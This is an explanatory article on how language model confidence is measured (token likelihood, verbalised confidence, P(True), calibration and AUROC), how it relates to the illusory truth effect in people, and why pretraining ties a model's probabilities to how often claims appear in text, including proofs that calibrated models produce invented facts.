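# Fluency, familiarity and token probability in language model confidence

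## What do confidence, fluency and familiarity mean for a language model?

A language model writes text by giving a probability to every word or word piece that could come next, picking one, and repeating the step. Researchers estimate a model's confidence in an answer from these probabilities or by asking the model how sure it is. The model learns the probabilities from text that people wrote, so an answer may have a high probability because it is true, because people often repeat it, or because its wording follows smoothly from the question. Psychologists have found a related effect in people, who tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process.

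Suppose a user asks a model who invented the telephone, and the model answers "Alexander Graham Bell". The user replies, without giving reasons, that this is wrong and that it was Antonio Meucci. The model can repeat its answer, qualify it or withdraw it. A developer might build in a probability-based rule, under which the model keeps a disputed answer whenever its confidence in that answer is high. But Bell's name appears near the word "telephone" in a great many schoolbooks and encyclopaedias, and a model that learned from them would give his name a high probability whether or not historians had correctly settled who invented the telephone first. How well the rule works depends on which of several possible measures of confidence it uses.

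### Confidence read from the answer's own words

A token is a word or word piece, and token probability is the probability a model gives to the next token, given the text before it. For simplicity, this invented example treats each word of "Alexander Graham Bell" as one token. The model gives "Alexander" a probability of 0.60 after the question, "Graham" 0.90 once "Alexander" has been added, and "Bell" 0.95 after both. The answer likelihood is the product of these probabilities, 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513.

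This product has an obvious defect. Every extra token multiplies it by a number below one, so a long answer scores worse than a short one merely for being long. The usual repair is the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer *a* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ after a question *x*:

$$\bar{p}(a \mid x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

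The cube root of 0.513 is about 0.80. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, is the reciprocal of that figure, or about 1.25. The model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.25 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means that the model assigns the text a high probability.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean as their token score and caution that it is not necessarily the probability that an answer is correct. In the Bell example, nearly all the doubt about who invented the telephone is in the first token, which has a probability of 0.60. "Graham" and "Bell" are probable mostly because they complete the name, yet they raise the geometric mean to 0.80. If the model gave the one-word answer "Bell" a probability of 0.20, that answer would have a length-normalised likelihood of 0.20 and a perplexity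 of 5, although it makes the same claim. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) notes that the measure reflects only how likely the model is to generate the sequence.

One way round the problem of wording is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes this as another way to infer confidence. Counting "Bell" and "Alexander Graham Bell" as one answer gives a combined probability of about 0.71, which is closer to a probability for the claim than either score alone. This is still the probability that the model will make the claim, rather than that the claim is true, because a model that had thoroughly learned a popular error would repeat it just as consistently.

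### Confidence the model reports when asked

Verbalised confidence is the certainty a model states in words or numbers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by asking the model, in a follow-up message, for only the probability that its guess is correct. Numbers are easier to work with than phrases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, among people, "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%.

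A stated number is also text, and a model has to learn how to use it. An early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained a model on arithmetic questions with a confidence level attached to each answer. In one version, the researchers replaced ordered labels such as "low" and "high" with arbitrary first names ("john", "sam", "matt"), and the names worked very slightly better. So a label can convey information about accuracy without having the word's ordinary meaning.

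The remaining measure is the model's probability that a proposed answer is true, usually written P(True). It goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, in which the model first proposes an answer and then evaluates it. In the version that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses, the model sees the question and the proposed answer and must reply with the single word "True" or "False". The researchers then compute:

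$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives 0.72 to "True", 0.08 to "False" and the remaining 0.20 to other words, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. P(True) is also based on token probabilities, but the word being scored is a judgement, and it is the same for every answer. The length of Bell's name and the predictability of "Graham" therefore no longer enter the calculation directly.

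*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown, which inflates P(True) whether or not the answer is correct. The paper corrects for this by also computing P(True) for several wrong alternatives and scoring the answer relative to them. For example, a P(True) of 0.90 for Bell means little if the same model gives Meucci 0.85.

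### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A confidence score can have either property without the other.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, define perfect calibration as Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*, where *C* is the confidence and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its *N* answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight the gap by the number of answers in the bin, |*I_b*|. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

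$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(I_b) - \text{conf}(I_b)\bigr|$$

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Take two models that give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong:

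| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 92% | 0.29 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B is very overconfident. Its confidence is off by 0.05 on each of seven answers and by 0.85 on each of three, an average of 0.29, but it is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one.

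If a user disputes all ten answers and the probability-based rule has a threshold of 90%, Model B keeps its seven right answers and gives up its three errors. Model A gives up all ten answers, and with a threshold of 60% it would keep all ten, including the errors. The rule therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration matters for setting the threshold. A developer who took Model B's percentages at face value and set the threshold at 80% would have it keep all three errors.

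Real models show both patterns in milder form. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted its answers among a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After training, its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower. Steyvers and Peters show a pattern closer to Model B in the much older GPT-3.5, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778 and was higher than its accuracy.

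AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a confidence score can do well by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. A dispute like the one with the user who says "Meucci" instead requires judging which of two answers to the same question is right. Kim and Kang tested this by giving models either the reference answer or another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question and having them write only the probability, and the stated confidence barely distinguished the reference answers from the wrong ones.

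### Common, easily worded, or true

The Bell answer has three properties that are easy to confuse: how common the claim is in text, how easily a given wording follows from the context, and how likely the claim is to be true. These can differ in ordinary cases. The birth year of a village schoolteacher may be true but appear in only one parish register, while popular myths are common and false. A competent model will give "brains" a probability close to 1 after the words "It is a myth that people use only ten per cent of their". That probability is high because the myth is common, and it should not be read as confidence in the myth, which the sentence denies.

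Subtraction can correct for part of the effect of familiarity. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) scores an answer by its log-likelihood given the question minus its log-likelihood with the question's content removed. If "Alexander Graham Bell" had a length-normalised likelihood of 0.80 after the question and 0.20 without it, the corrected score would be log 0.80 − log 0.20, or about 1.39, meaning that the question made the tokens four times as probable on a geometric average. The subtraction removes the advantage a name has just because it is a common string. It does not remove the effect of people having often written that name in reply to that question, so a widespread false answer would still get a higher score.

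For a language model, familiarity can only mean how much related text was probably in its training data, whereas for a person it is the sense of having met something before. Outsiders can rarely count that text, so they use popularity as a stand-in, such as the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity.

"Fluency" is an analogy when applied to a model. In psychology, processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in or recalls information, and the person can notice that ease. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of whether models can monitor their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) class human feelings of knowing and confidence as subjective internal states. A perplexity of 1.25 doesn't imply such a state, or even less work, since a standard model does about the same computation for a probable token as for an improbable one. Liu and colleagues also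 report the view that models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training data, but leave the question open. The measures can be useful either way. Steyvers and Peters compare them to experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are surer of. The waiting is evidence about the decision whether or not the rat feels anything.

### Holding firm and giving way

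Philosophers have written about how a person should respond to an objection like the user's. Steadfastness is keeping one's answer when another person disagrees, and conciliation is moving towards the other's view. The test case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone equally familiar with the evidence and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. David Christensen defends conciliation in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). He imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who split a restaurant bill and get different shares, $43 and $45, and he thinks each should now find the two figures about equally likely. Adam Elga also defends conciliation, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He argues that anyone who gave their own verdict a 70% chance of being right in every such dispute would end up convinced they were the better judge without checking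 any results, which he considers absurd. Thomas Kelly defends steadfastness in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006). He holds that once a person has examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it irrational to go on believing as before. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he revises parts of this position but still rejects giving both views equal weight.

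None of them treats being very sure as enough. On Kelly's early view, what matters is who read the evidence correctly, and the party who misread it may be just as confident. In an example of Christensen's, he adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery, finds no match, and is more than 99.9999% sure that it lost. The friend then adds them up and announces a win. His confidence should collapse, because she is no more likely than he is to have made the adding mistake. Christensen treats high confidence as a sign that the reasoning behind it was of a reliable kind. If the friend at the restaurant had said $450, more than the whole bill, he could stick with his answer of $43, because a common-sense check that a share can't exceed the bill fails much less often than mental arithmetic.

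Elga defines the role of confidence more exactly, by counting how sure each party was among the circumstances of the disagreement. The probability a person gives to being right should equal the probability they would have given, before working through the question, to being right in a dispute under those circumstances. For a model, this can be estimated as the share of past disputed answers with a score this high that were correct. Elga's formula also covers advisors who are better or worse judges than the person they disagree with, which matters because a user and a model are rarely peers. The model has learned from far more text than the user will ever read, but the user may have a document that the model has never seen.

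## Why do people take easily processed claims to be true?

Christensen treats a person's high confidence as a sign of reliable reasoning. Confidence is a less useful sign if it also rises just because the person has met the claim before. Psychologists have been measuring such a rise since 1977 and call it the illusory truth effect. People judge repeated statements truer than new ones, even when they have learned nothing that bears on either. The effect is well established. Most researchers explain it by processing fluency, since repetition makes a statement easier to take in, but this explanation is less certain.

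### What repetition does to ratings of truth

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked participants three times, at two-week intervals, how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered areas such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. One true statement was "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and one false one was "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). Ratings rose for statements that were repeated across sessions and did not change for the others. The rise occurred for false statements as well as true ones, so participants can't simply have been looking up the answers between sessions.

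Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 early studies and measured in two ways how much repetition raises a statement's truth rating. Ratings rose from the first encounter to the second with an effect size *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Repeated statements were also rated higher than new ones in the same test, with a *d* of about 0.5.

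A later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that some studies without significant results were never published. The researchers therefore corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Across 182 studies with 31,184 participants, the corrected effect was *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44 (*g* is a version of *d* adjusted for small samples). The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, but it varied a great deal from study to study. The differences in method that the researchers coded explained only about 37% of that variation.

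Most experiments use three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, went up to 27. Participants first rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which kept coming back. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones from 1 to 6. The two experiments, with 51 and 57 participants, gave these average ratings:

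| Times seen in the first session | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. Hassan and Barber describe the relation as logarithmic. The average correlation of ratings with log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of exposures, was 0.56, compared with 0.47 for *n* itself. However, the ratings flatten even sooner than a logarithm does. If one exposure adds 0.62 points, a logarithmic curve would have nine exposures add about 2.1, but they added 1.14. These effects are also large for the field, where the pooled estimate of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale, given the spread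 of ratings in the first experiment.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement raised participants' ratings of its truth even when a later check showed that they knew better. Many researchers had assumed that knowledge would limit the effect, so that no amount of repetition would persuade people that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods* quotes one of the statements, "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots". Reading it made people more inclined to believe it later, including people who could correctly name the kilt when asked.

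In a second experiment, 40 undergraduates judged statements simply true or untrue. The researchers fitted a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the end of a branching path and estimates how often people take each branch, such as consulting their knowledge or relying on fluency. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge, and called this "knowledge neglect". *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), which re-examines the work, describes fluency as dominant in the model. A higher truth rating doesn't necessarily mean that a person accepts a claim, since they can move from "definitely false" to "probably false". The evidence on absurd claims is mixed. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment that found the illusory truth effect for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", while Ye and colleagues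 report that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

### Ease as a learned cue to truth

According to the fluency account, people learn from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones, so they come to use ease as a cue to truth. How well this works depends on what they usually hear. In the laboratory, statements become easier to process because the experimenter repeats them, which has no bearing on whether they are true. Participants don't attribute the ease to repetition, so they treat it as evidence that the statement is true.

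If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even without repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by varying the colour of text on a white screen. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. The difference was small (*d* of about 0.13).

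The finding that people judge high-contrast statements to be truer now looks doubtful. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments, one of them preregistered. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the contrast did affect how easily they processed the text, but they did not judge the high-contrast statements any truer. A sudden switch from hard to easy text, which an earlier study had found to matter, made no difference either. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

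Training experiments support the idea that people learn the link between ease and truth. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes one that Christian Unkelbach published in 2007. In its learning phase, easily read statements tended to be false. Afterwards, participants reversed their usual tendency and judged the harder statements true more often. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) reports that the link was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. One explanation is that repetition does more than make a sentence easier to read.

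Another possible explanation is that easy processing produces a brief pleasant feeling, which people take as evidence of truth. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, flashed a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds between each statement and the truth judgement. A sad face reduced the effect of repetition, but only when a week had passed since the first exposure. In a second experiment, the researchers falsely told some participants that hidden images might be influencing their mood. Repetition had a smaller effect on these participants, as would be expected if they attributed the pleasant feeling to the images and stopped treating it as evidence.

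### Remembering the statement

A more ordinary explanation is memory. A person who recognises a statement may reason that somebody must have asserted it, or may remember where it came from and whether the source was reliable. When the memory is vaguer, the statement just seems familiar.

Conscious recollection can't fully explain why people take familiar claims to be true. According to Oxford University Press' *arcapalooza discovery lab*, a teaching demonstration, participants who relied on recollection alone would reject statements they had earlier learned were false. In typical data from this kind of experiment, though, they call such statements true more often than unfamiliar ones. But people do use what they remember. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, statements that came with a sign of falsehood at first exposure later got slightly lower ratings than new ones, on average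 (*g* = −0.18). Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, accordingly treat the truth effect as the product of two processes, controlled recollection and automatic fluency.

The delay between exposure and test helps to separate the influence of fluency from that of memory. Stump and colleagues describe an experiment by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder in which participants judged the truth of statements at first sight and again later. Repetition affected their judgments after a week but not after ten minutes. After ten minutes people can presumably still remember their first verdict and repeat it. After a week they have forgotten much of it, and fluency has more influence.

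### How the parts of a statement fit together

Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a referential theory, in which people judge a statement's truth by how its parts connect in memory. Some ideas, such as "student" and "teacher", are already linked, while others, such as "sailor" and "secretary", are not. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" for the first time may know of Chile but not link Osorno to it. Reading the sentence creates or strengthens that link. When the person reads it again, the parts fit together, which makes the sentence both easier to process and more believable. The theory therefore treats fluency as a result of coherence.

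The two accounts make different predictions about contradictions. After reading that Osorno is in Chile, a person should find "Osorno is in Peru" easier to process than a sentence about a city they have never heard of. If ease alone made statements seem true, the Peru sentence should therefore seem truer. Under the referential theory, it should seem less true, because it conflicts with the newly learned link between Osorno and Chile. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, report that Unkelbach and Rom ran this kind of test with 89 participants. The participants responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements but judged the contradictions less true, which is hard to explain by fluency alone.

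Mikell and Powell objected that nobody had warned the participants in that experiment that some of the statements were false, so they might reasonably have believed what they read. In three preregistered experiments, Mikell and Powell told participants that the statements could be true or false. They also tested more distant implications. For example, one false premise was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986", and the matching test item was the true statement "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003". The two sentences share few words, and to see that they conflict, a reader has to work out that Columbia carried astronauts and that its break-up would have killed them.

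Participants who had seen a premise gave lower ratings to statements it contradicted and higher ratings to statements it implied. On the scale of the statistical model, the effect of implication was 0.17, 0.38 and 0.14 in the three experiments. The lower bounds of the 95% intervals were 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, so the first and third results only just exclude zero. Mikell and Powell conclude that exposure changes what people believe as well as how easy a sentence feels. That would also fit Daniel Gilbert's older proposal that people believe an idea by default when they take it in and have to reject it afterwards.

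Fluency, memory and coherence can all operate at once, so the experiments don't require choosing just one explanation. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the build-up of information towards "true" or "false". People read repeated items faster and started out leaning towards "true". When the analysis included reading time, it also showed that they built up information faster. The study attributes the truth effect to a combination of these.

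### What weakens the effect

Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it removes most of the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues put the effect at *g* = 0.10 in studies that did so, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Mikell and Powell's experiments found a similar difference. Participants who first rated whether the false premises were true later rated them about the same as new ones, while those who first rated how interesting the premises were showed a clear effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on fluency. The protection seems to fade after about two days.

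General warnings that some statements are false made no reliable difference in the pooled studies. Feedback about particular statements worked much better. When experimenters told participants at the end of the exposure phase which statements were false, participants later rated those statements as far less true than new ones (*g* = −1.12, from seven effect sizes). Statements with labels, such as a note that a fact-checker disputed the claim, were rated about as true as new ones (*g* = 0.04, from five). These averages come from few studies, which also differed in other respects, so the ranking is tentative.

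The effect also depends on the material, and was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard trivia statements (0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more wary, and note that researchers did not always choose headlines whose truth was unclear. Repetition can also lower belief when people notice a motive for it. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which readers saw an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, who claimed up to seven times that microcredits reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust him less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim.

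### Judging one's own knowledge

People use similar cues to judge what they know. The feeling of knowing is the sense that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. Asher Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot found in 2001 that this feeling is stronger when the terms of the question are familiar and when more comes to mind during the search for an answer. In their account, familiar terms encourage a person to keep searching, and whatever then comes to mind strengthens the feeling, even if it is wrong. Someone asked who invented the telephone may feel sure they know before any name comes to mind, because telephones are familiar.

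Common words have a similar effect on people's predictions about their own memory. Jia, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Word Frequency on Judgments of Learning*, had 30 students study 32 Chinese words and estimate, after each, their chance of recalling it later. The common words occurred at least 185 times per million words of text and the rare ones at most nine times. Students gave the common words higher estimates and also recalled more of them.

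Jia and colleagues found little evidence that fluency explains why students expect to remember common words better than rare ones. When students could study each word for as long as they liked, they spent about the same time on common words (6.43 seconds) as on rare ones (6.70). Printing the words in a hard-to-read font did not shrink the gap between their estimates for common and rare words. Students also expected common words to be more memorable before they had studied them, when they could not yet have noticed how easy each word was to process. The researchers conclude that a belief about common words explains much of the gap, though they acknowledge that their measures may have missed some effect of fluency.

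## Why does training on text tie probability to frequency?

Experiments have shown that people give more credence to claims they have met before. In a language model, a similar link between frequency and probability follows mathematically from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant and change the link without removing it.

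### The loss that pretraining minimises

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

where *p* is the distribution of the training text and *p̂* is the model's own distribution. A text to which the model gives a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

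For a single context, let *qᵢ* be the share of the training text in which continuation *i* follows, and *pᵢ* the model's probability for it. The loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first part on the right depends only on the text, so changing the model does not affect it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when every *pᵢ* equals *qᵢ*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for each continuation matches that continuation's share of the text.

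Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". In this invented case, 70 continue with "visible", which is a myth, and 30 with "invisible", which is true. If the model gives the myth a probability *p*, its loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). The slope of this curve is zero at *p* = 0.7:

| Probability given to the myth | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
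|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (natural logarithm) | 3.23 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Suppose 70% of the documents that discuss a question in astronomy continue with a myth and 30% with the truth. The ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated to the text but puts 70% confidence in a false claim. A model that gave the truth 99% would have about five times the minimum loss.

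Something similar holds for whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence by how often it gave its most common answer, whatever the wording. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where this confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most common answer on those questions, and pretraining should find such a simple improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. The researchers proved parts of the argument and supported the rest with experiments, in which base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

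Their argument also assumes that the test questions and correct answers resemble a fairly large part of the pretraining text. That is plausible for ordinary trivia, where most writers get the answer right, but not for the Great Wall example. Good calibration on a trivia test is therefore weak evidence about calibration on questions where most of the text is wrong.

### Why the result is more than a vote count

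The ideal predictor matches the shares within each context. Suppose 20 of the 100 documents are astronomy textbooks, of which 18 state the truth, and the other 80 are casual web pages, of which 12 do. The totals are still 70 and 30, but the ideal predictor would assign the truth a probability of 0.90 after a textbook opening and 0.15 after a casual one. A model's confidence in a claim can therefore vary widely with the text before it.

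In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, for 15,155 metaphorical words in sentences. After 128 training steps, surprisal in the smallest model of the open Pythia family had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the training data. The model had learned little more than which words are common. With further training, the correlation fell to about 0.60, and it was lower in larger models. Word frequency still affects a fully trained model's predictions, but much of what it predicts depends on context.

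*Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (Parashar, Chagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The models gave rare tokens lower confidence on average, but recovered them comparatively easily when most of the surrounding text was visible.

Models also generalise, so they can give a high probability to a sentence that appears nowhere in their training text. Whether this favours the truth depends on how consistent the errors in that text are. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on data in which correct and incorrect answers were equally common. When the errors all followed one false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one in 47.0% of pairs, which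 is close to chance. The figure was 79.1% with two false rules and 86.1% with five. Larger models in the study also did not learn to prefer the truth over a single coherent false rule.

Much of the truth's advantage came from the errors being split among different false versions. When the researchers added up the probability of all the false versions, the correct answers had less than half of the total, even with five rules. In the Great Wall case, if the 70 false documents were split evenly among seven wrong answers, the truth would be the most probable answer at 0.30. Popular myths do not split this way, because the people who repeat them make the same mistake.

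### True statements that occur together

A document's other statements are part of the context too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page with the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to include the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that can detect unreliable pages will therefore predict the rest of their text better, which lowers its loss.

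The researchers looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled mentions were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "the bridge did not collapse" counts as a false event even when the sentence is true.

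The toy experiment tests whether a model would exploit such clustering if it existed. Each training sequence had four parts, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability *ρ* both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. With very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is lowers the loss on the final answer by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

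bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer learned the distinction. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches. Around batch 7,500, a linear classifier could suddenly tell true sequences from false ones using the model's internal activations. At about the same time, the model began giving the correct second answer a lower probability when the first answer was false. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts went through the same two phases.

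Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise the correct answer's probability again. So the model represents something like truth, which affects what it writes.

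In the toy data, however, the "true" answer is the one that usually follows the subject, and the false answers are random. By that definition, "visible" would be the true answer about the Great Wall. Co-occurrence could still help if the 30 documents that correctly say "invisible" are also accurate about other things, because accurate statements earlier in a text would then make "invisible" more probable. It would not help if people who are careful about everything else repeat the myth.

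### What writers leave out and what they repeat

Text is also an imperfect record of what people believe, because writers seldom state what every reader already knows. For example, they are more likely to mention a sheep's color when it is black than when it is white. A model could therefore give an obvious truth a low probability in contexts where people would mention only exceptions.

Debunking a myth can raise the probability a model gives it, because the debunking repeats the myth. Suppose that 70 of 100 documents continue with "visible", and 25 of those 70 then add "but this is false". Only 45 writers now assert the myth and 55 reject it, yet the ideal predictor still gives "visible" a probability of 0.7. The model predicts that word from the text before it, so a correction afterwards doesn't change the word's probability. A correction placed first, as in "It is a myth that", creates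 a different context with its own probabilities. The size of the effect in a real model depends on how often corrections come first and on what the model infers from the rest of the document.

### Errors on facts that appear only once

Frequency causes errors even when every training document is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Their argument starts from a result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of future ones will be about birthdays the model has never seen.

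If a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements of birthdays that were not in its training data, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The model can't distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and each unknown birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The model therefore invents birthdays about 20% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala assumed independent training documents, no factual errors, at most one fact per document and no prompt. They also required that no unseen fact be much more probable than the rest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". They compared writing valid text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid, and showed that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. For arbitrary facts, with *N* training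 examples and a probability of at least 99%, their bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays with sr = 0.20 and *δ* = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

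The term *δ* compares how often the model gives training texts and its own texts a probability above a certain threshold. It equals the slope of the loss with respect to rescaling the probabilities above that threshold. If *δ* isn't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so pretraining should make it small. A system that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" could avoid all these errors, but it would predict text poorly. The theorem therefore applies to well-trained base models and does not make invented facts inevitable in every system.

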